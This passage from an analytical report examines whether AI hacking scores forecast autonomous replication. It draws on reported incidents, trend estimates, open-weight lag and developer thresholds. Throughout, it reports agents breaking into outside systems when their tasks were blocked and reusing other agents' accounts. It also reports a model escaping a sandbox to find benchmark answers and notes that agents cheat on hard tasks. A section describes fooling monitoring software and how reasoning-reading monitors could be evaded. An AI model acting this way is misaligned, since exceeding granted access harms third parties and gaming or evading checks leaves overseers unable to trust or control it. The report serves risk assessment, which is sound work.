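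However, the agents' work outlasted the agents that started it. In the 19 July break-in, agents based on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. AISI's agents similarly reused one another's accounts. This would not count as replication under definitions that require a new copy of the weights. It is also much less dangerous than true replication as long as the operators supply the new agents, because the activity ends when they stop.

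The incidents provide evidence about detection, which ranges hardly test. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its own January case. An agent that copied itself to a poorly watched company might have days or months before anyone looked for it. But Anthropic's runs lasted no more than about 34 hours, so they could not show whether an agent can keep its access for days or months.

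### Selection and the cases outside hacking tests

The incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often deployed models attack real systems. An agent in a hacking test has been told to attack something, so attacking the wrong target departs less from its instructions than it would for an agent booking a hotel. The testers had also removed filters that customers would face. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its tests suggest that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

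Cases that became public in September make it harder to dismiss the incidents as a product of hacking tests. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on OpenAI agents that were doing ordinary data-gathering tasks in May and June. When websites blocked them, the agents looked for other ways to get the data. Attempts on a university library and an American public data site apparently failed. On 18 June, agents gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics service and reached some non-public files, though the authorities had found no evidence that the agents saw patients' records. An attempt on another Australian agency a few days later obtained no private information.

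Australia criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify it. *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act* (Knox, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the June break-in public. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said the company was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation.

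The number of such cases depends on what counts as an attack. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, found that OpenAI agents took data from 55 websites between March and 20 September. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, notes that most of the data was public, so many of these cases are closer to aggressive scraping than to a break-in. But the records also show that agents tried to find exposed configuration files and create accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange in September, so the activity may have continued after OpenAI tightened its controls.

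These cases support the explanation based on blocked tasks, because nobody had told the agents to hack anything. They do not show that customers' agents behave the same way, since OpenAI's review concerns training and evaluation.

The list of known incidents depends on who has searched for them. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a further case that Irregular had found. AISI cites a news report that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. Developers that have not searched their records may have had similar incidents without knowing.

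Selection also affects the comparison with hacking scores. Investigators tend to study the runs in which something went wrong, but judging whether skill predicts escape also requires runs in which an equally skilled agent got stuck and had a way out but did not take it. AISI's 122 runs and its September simulations include some of these. The published figures for the larger OpenAI and Anthropic cases do not separate such runs from those in which the agent solved its task.

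## Trend forecasts and danger thresholds built on hacking scores

Incident reports come after the event, so governments and AI companies also use hacking scores to anticipate danger. They extrapolate from past scores to forecast future ones, and they set a level of hacking skill at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. How much warning either practice gives of autonomous replication depends on how closely hacking scores correlate with the other abilities replication requires.

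### How a time horizon works

Percentage scores make poor trend lines because they stop at 100%. METR's alternative, the time horizon, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. Evaluators time human experts on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating its success rate to the experts' times. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, the horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, typically 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, although the model may need ten minutes or a whole day.

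If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. On METR's software tasks, the best models' 50% horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* also gives a simple reason to expect exponential growth. Suppose a task consists of *n* independent steps and the model fails at each with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the required success rate *q* gives

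n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) ÷ ε

A model that fails at 1% of steps completes 69-step tasks half the time. If it fails at 0.5% of steps, that length, called its horizon, rises to 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate shrinks by a fixed proportion each month, the horizon grows exponentially.

The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate that evaluators require. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps can manage 69 steps at 50% reliability, 22 at 80% and one at 99%. These numbers are rough because real agents correct some of their mistakes. But an agent needs high reliability to keep its copies running, so the usual 50% horizon overstates how close it is to being able to do so.

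### AISI's estimates and their record

AISI calculates cyber horizons from a suite of self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 at 80% reliability.

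Other researchers found similar rates. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he called a rough research note. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later tested models with help from ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

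| Estimate | Kind of task | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | Previous five years | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Not given | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI's estimate from METR's data | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

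The studies differ much less on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Lyptus put the best models of February 2026 at 3.2 hours, a figure quoted in Clark's *Import AI 452* (2026). That is 32 times as long. Seven months of growth at Peters's rate would have produced a horizon of only about 16 minutes. Different tasks and token budgets probably explain most of the gap. A forecast that combines one study's starting point with another's growth rate could therefore be badly wrong.

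Small changes in the doubling time can also shift a forecast substantially. Suppose that replication requires tasks that would take an expert 80 hours (two working weeks), and that the current horizon is one hour. The horizon would have to double 6.3 times, which takes 51 months if each doubling takes eight months, but only 30 months if each takes 4.7. AISI's revision from eight months to 4.7, made three months after its first estimate, would therefore have brought the forecast date forward by 21 months.

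Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, substantially exceeded even AISI's faster trend. AISI doesn't give a horizon for either model, but its estimate for an earlier one allows a rough comparison. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Growth at the faster rate would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April. AISI's trend line was higher than this, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacker at the time, but even ten times 40 minutes is less than seven hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

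Two exceptional models from rival companies in the same month are harder to dismiss as a fluke than one would be. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one model family. But AISI was unsure whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and it had also warned that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

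A horizon can be measured only if a model starts to fail as tasks get longer, and by then these models hardly failed on the suite. AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The suite also has only six long tasks. Even if a model solves all six, its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 54%, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval, so the suite cannot establish 80% reliability at eight hours.

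AISI also expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did, a third miss in the same direction. Three misses are too few to establish a bias, and they are not independent, because all of them reflect the same burst of progress in 2026. They are still a good reason to plan for progress at least as fast as a published doubling time implies.

Task length may also be the wrong thing to forecast. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents already complete some software projects that would take humans weeks. Grey and Segerie's argument that replication would require weeks of work is therefore less reassuring than it was when horizons were about two hours. In MirrorCode, one of the report's examples, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing the source code, so it is a black-box test that involves no hacking. Agents did this well where they could easily check their own progress,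 but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A replicating agent would need all three abilities, and a longer horizon on easily checked tasks is little evidence that it has them.

### How much hacking scores add to general ability

METR's software horizon and AISI's cyber horizon have been doubling at nearly the same rate. We would expect this if both mostly measured general ability, and several studies of other benchmarks suggest that such tests do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covered 421 models and twelve benchmarks, and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

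Some of that correlation may exist only because newer models score higher on everything, so the second study adjusts for release date before estimating how many separate abilities the scores reflect. Even if a single factor underlies the scores, the tests aren't all interchangeable. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a coding test and a hard knowledge test had a correlation of only 0.04, although some of the paper's comparisons use as few as five models.

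Neither study looked at hacking, but *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. It found that adding tasks to a benchmark may not measure much that is new, and that total scores provide limited evidence of specialised skills. High scores on five similar hacking tests are therefore closer to one independent warning than to five.

These figures make it possible to estimate how well a hacking score should predict replication if it measured nothing except general ability. In that case, the correlation between hacking and replication would be

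r(hacking, replication) = r(hacking, general) × r(general, replication)

In the Fudan experiment, general ability had a correlation of 0.69 with successful replication. The average pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79. If a hacking benchmark correlates that closely with general ability, general ability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.55 (0.79 × 0.69) between hacking scores and replication. The observed correlation would have to be higher than that to show a specific connection between hacking and replication. If it were 0.7, for example, the correlation among models of equal general ability would be about 0.35.

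This is only a rough reference point, because the two numbers come from different sets of models. But it shows how easily a respectable correlation could arise even if hacking skill had no special importance. Palisade's figure of 0.19 is lower than this reference point, though its break-ins were too easy for a fair comparison.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of abilities rising together. At its launch, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations; and 100% on ExploitBench. But its ability to evade security tools lagged behind, remaining almost the same as its predecessor's.

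A model's ability scores seem to be a poor guide to how it is inclined to behave. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared scores from 56 benchmarks and found weak or negative correlations between tests of capability and tests of safety. This is only indirect evidence about replication, because the safety tests covered matters such as bias and privacy, not escape.

### How Moonshot lowered a hacking score

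If general ability drives hacking scores, a developer should find it difficult to keep a model's hacking score low while improving its other abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it released the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

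| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the hacking improvement therefore came without the attack material, as expected if the shared-skills argument is right. The launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, across hundreds of kinds of task, and reports gains in every one.

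A developer can lower a model's hacking score while leaving most of its autonomy in place, which makes the score less reliable as a warning sign. An alarm set at 85% would have flagged DeepSeek's model and the version of K3.1 Pro made without the cuts to attack material, but not the version Moonshot released. Removing that material should not make a model worse at renting a server, installing software or recovering from a crash. The released K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents working at a command line, ahead of Astra's 58.2%, even though Moonshot says its model remains behind the best closed models at hacking.

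That conclusion is an inference, because the published comparison between the two versions covers hacking but not general tasks. Moonshot could test it by giving both versions the same replication task and supplying working access. If they do equally well, the lower hacking score is no evidence of a lower replication risk. The cut may still be worthwhile because it makes the model somewhat less useful to criminals and might slow an agent that has to break into machines. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so the cut may not last.

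K3 is an even better reason to distrust low scores. It solved only a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, yet Constantin reports that it drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online.

### The open-weight lag

An open-weight model can copy itself without stealing anything, so the date when open-weight models match today's best closed models matters more for replication than the frontier itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare, because developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

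The lag varies with the measure. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, provides scores that can be used to estimate Kimi K3's lag too.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
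| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| First complete takeover of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (1 of 10) | Mythos Preview (3 of 10) | About 3 months |
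| Full control on ExploitBench | Kimi K3 (0 of 41) | The most cyber-capable models (20 of 41 on average) | Still open in July 2026 |

For the two models that AISI compared on both kinds of test, the lag was longer on the range than on short tasks. AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a stalled agent lacked hacking skill or long-term planning ability. If the problem was planning, open-weight models are further from autonomy than their short-task scores suggest. The first complete takeover gives the shortest lag, but that estimate is based on one successful attempt by Kimi K3.

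Little of this lag may remain when the public learns of a result. Astra, for example, came out on 3 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027, but AISI did not publish the Zero Energy result until 1 December, about three months after the release. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the most recent jumps, so the real date could be later. Deliberate cuts like Moonshot's could also delay it.

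To spread, a model needs machines that can run it as well as access to its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary server has. K3.1 Pro is more than 100 times as large as Qwen3.6-27B, the model that spread through four countries in Palisade's experiment. For a worm, the most important lag is probably between frontier models and models small enough to run on common machines, and AISI's estimate does not measure that lag.

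Running costs, however, favor DeepSeek V4-Pro. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agent that had to pay for its own computing could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it would also need more, since that model got less far. A lone agent on rented hardware might pay considerably more than the advertised prices.

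AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from it. Making a similar estimate for replication would require running the same replication tests on closed and open-weight models released at different dates.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Trends suggest when to expect dangerous capabilities, and thresholds oblige a company to respond to them. OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is to carry out a complete attack on a hardened target using a new strategy, given only a high-level goal, which is the kind of attack Zero Energy tests. The second is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical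 systems and build working exploits for them without human involvement.

Both conditions require some autonomy, because a person is not allowed to guide the steps. Neither requires the model to obtain weights, money or computing power, or to stay in place after an attack. A model could therefore meet either condition and still be unable to install a working copy of itself.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and extended automated monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers, which makes sense when a false alarm means a few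 weeks' delay and a missed danger could do far more harm.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had held back parts of the model's development while it tested safeguards, and decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI secured and released the model, but the outside world had only 27 days between the first announcement and Astra's release on 3 September.

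OpenAI says that its safeguards at this level have to address both the danger that people might use the model to attack others and the danger that the model itself might take unauthorised actions. The model could take such actions inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI is in effect using a hacking threshold to decide how tightly to contain a model, which is close to using hacking skill as a warning of escape.

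That warning has a poor record so far. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High before it took part in the July escape with a research model. The first Critical rating came seven weeks after the escape. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack, but they were not active in the test. A rating helps only if the company applies the matching precautions wherever the model runs.

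OpenAI named biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the kinds of capability its framework was meant to track. Neither of its Astra announcements mentions autonomous replication. There is a reasonable case for relying on the cyber threshold to cover replication, because copying a program harms nobody by itself and much of the harm that rogue copies could do would come through hacking. The precautions also overlap, since better protection for the weights and closer monitoring would hinder a closed model that tried to copy itself.

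But the cyber threshold would miss a model that can replicate without being an outstanding hacker. Most of the precautions also depend on the developer's control of the weights, so they would not stop an open-weight model after its release. And because Critical is the top level, all models above its threshold get the same rating. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in November, but the rating would not show whether that model is much closer to replication than its predecessor.

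### METR's alternative

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, starts from a feared outcome instead of a single skill. It examines whether agents inside an AI company could begin running without human knowledge or permission, and whether the company could find and stop them. Its *Progress Report* summarises the evidence on each part of this assessment.

To assess ability, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also collected information from the companies about how they used their agents. To assess willingness, it relied more on real incidents and gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It rated each incident by how far the agent exceeded its permissions and how much it tried to conceal. Although agents often cheated on hard tasks, METR knew of none that had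 taken an extreme action to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

METR also tested whether a company would notice a misbehaving model. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of such a model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher's private notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the software had read them. At the time, the best models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That judgement would not hold for models that can plan an attack without writing the plan down.

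METR doubted that a rogue deployment would be robust because agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. A hacking score could not have supported this judgement, because it depends as much on the company's defences as on the model, and one company might be able to contain a model that another could not.

The July incident two months later fits METR's assessment fairly well. Hundreds of agents acted together without permission, and OpenAI took days to trace the attack to them but was then able to stop them. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI had launched those agents itself and the activity was larger than "minimal" suggests.

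*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers adopt the same three-part approach, with separate evidence about means, motive and opportunity. If new findings undermine one part of the safety argument, the others may still hold. A company that relies only on its model's poor hacking skill loses its whole safety argument when a later model hacks well.

Anyone with a model and a benchmark can produce a hacking score in a few days, whereas METR's method can be used only as often as companies let outsiders in. It also covers only agents inside the companies, so it gives no direct warning about an open-weight model that somebody runs at home.

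### Forecasts of replication itself

No published forecast seems to give both a date and a probability for autonomous replication in the wild, although forecasters have put dates on many other AI milestones. METR came close when it predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", but it gave no probability, so nobody can score the prediction afterwards.

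A forecast that others could score would need an exact event and a deadline. It might ask, for example, whether an open-weight model will install working copies of itself on machines that nobody gave it, and keep at least one running for 30 days without human help, before the end of 2027. Forecasters could then use the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the copies appear, and lower scores are better. With several such questions, researchers could compare forecasters who had seen only general benchmark results with others who had also seen hacking scores. If the second group did no better, the hacking scores would have added nothing.

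The hardest part of forecasting autonomous replication might be determining whether it happened. Replication that stays hidden would be recorded as not having occurred, so the forecast would only cover replication that somebody detects. Forecasters would also need to estimate how likely defenders are to notice it, and defenders may be least likely to notice the models that replicate best.
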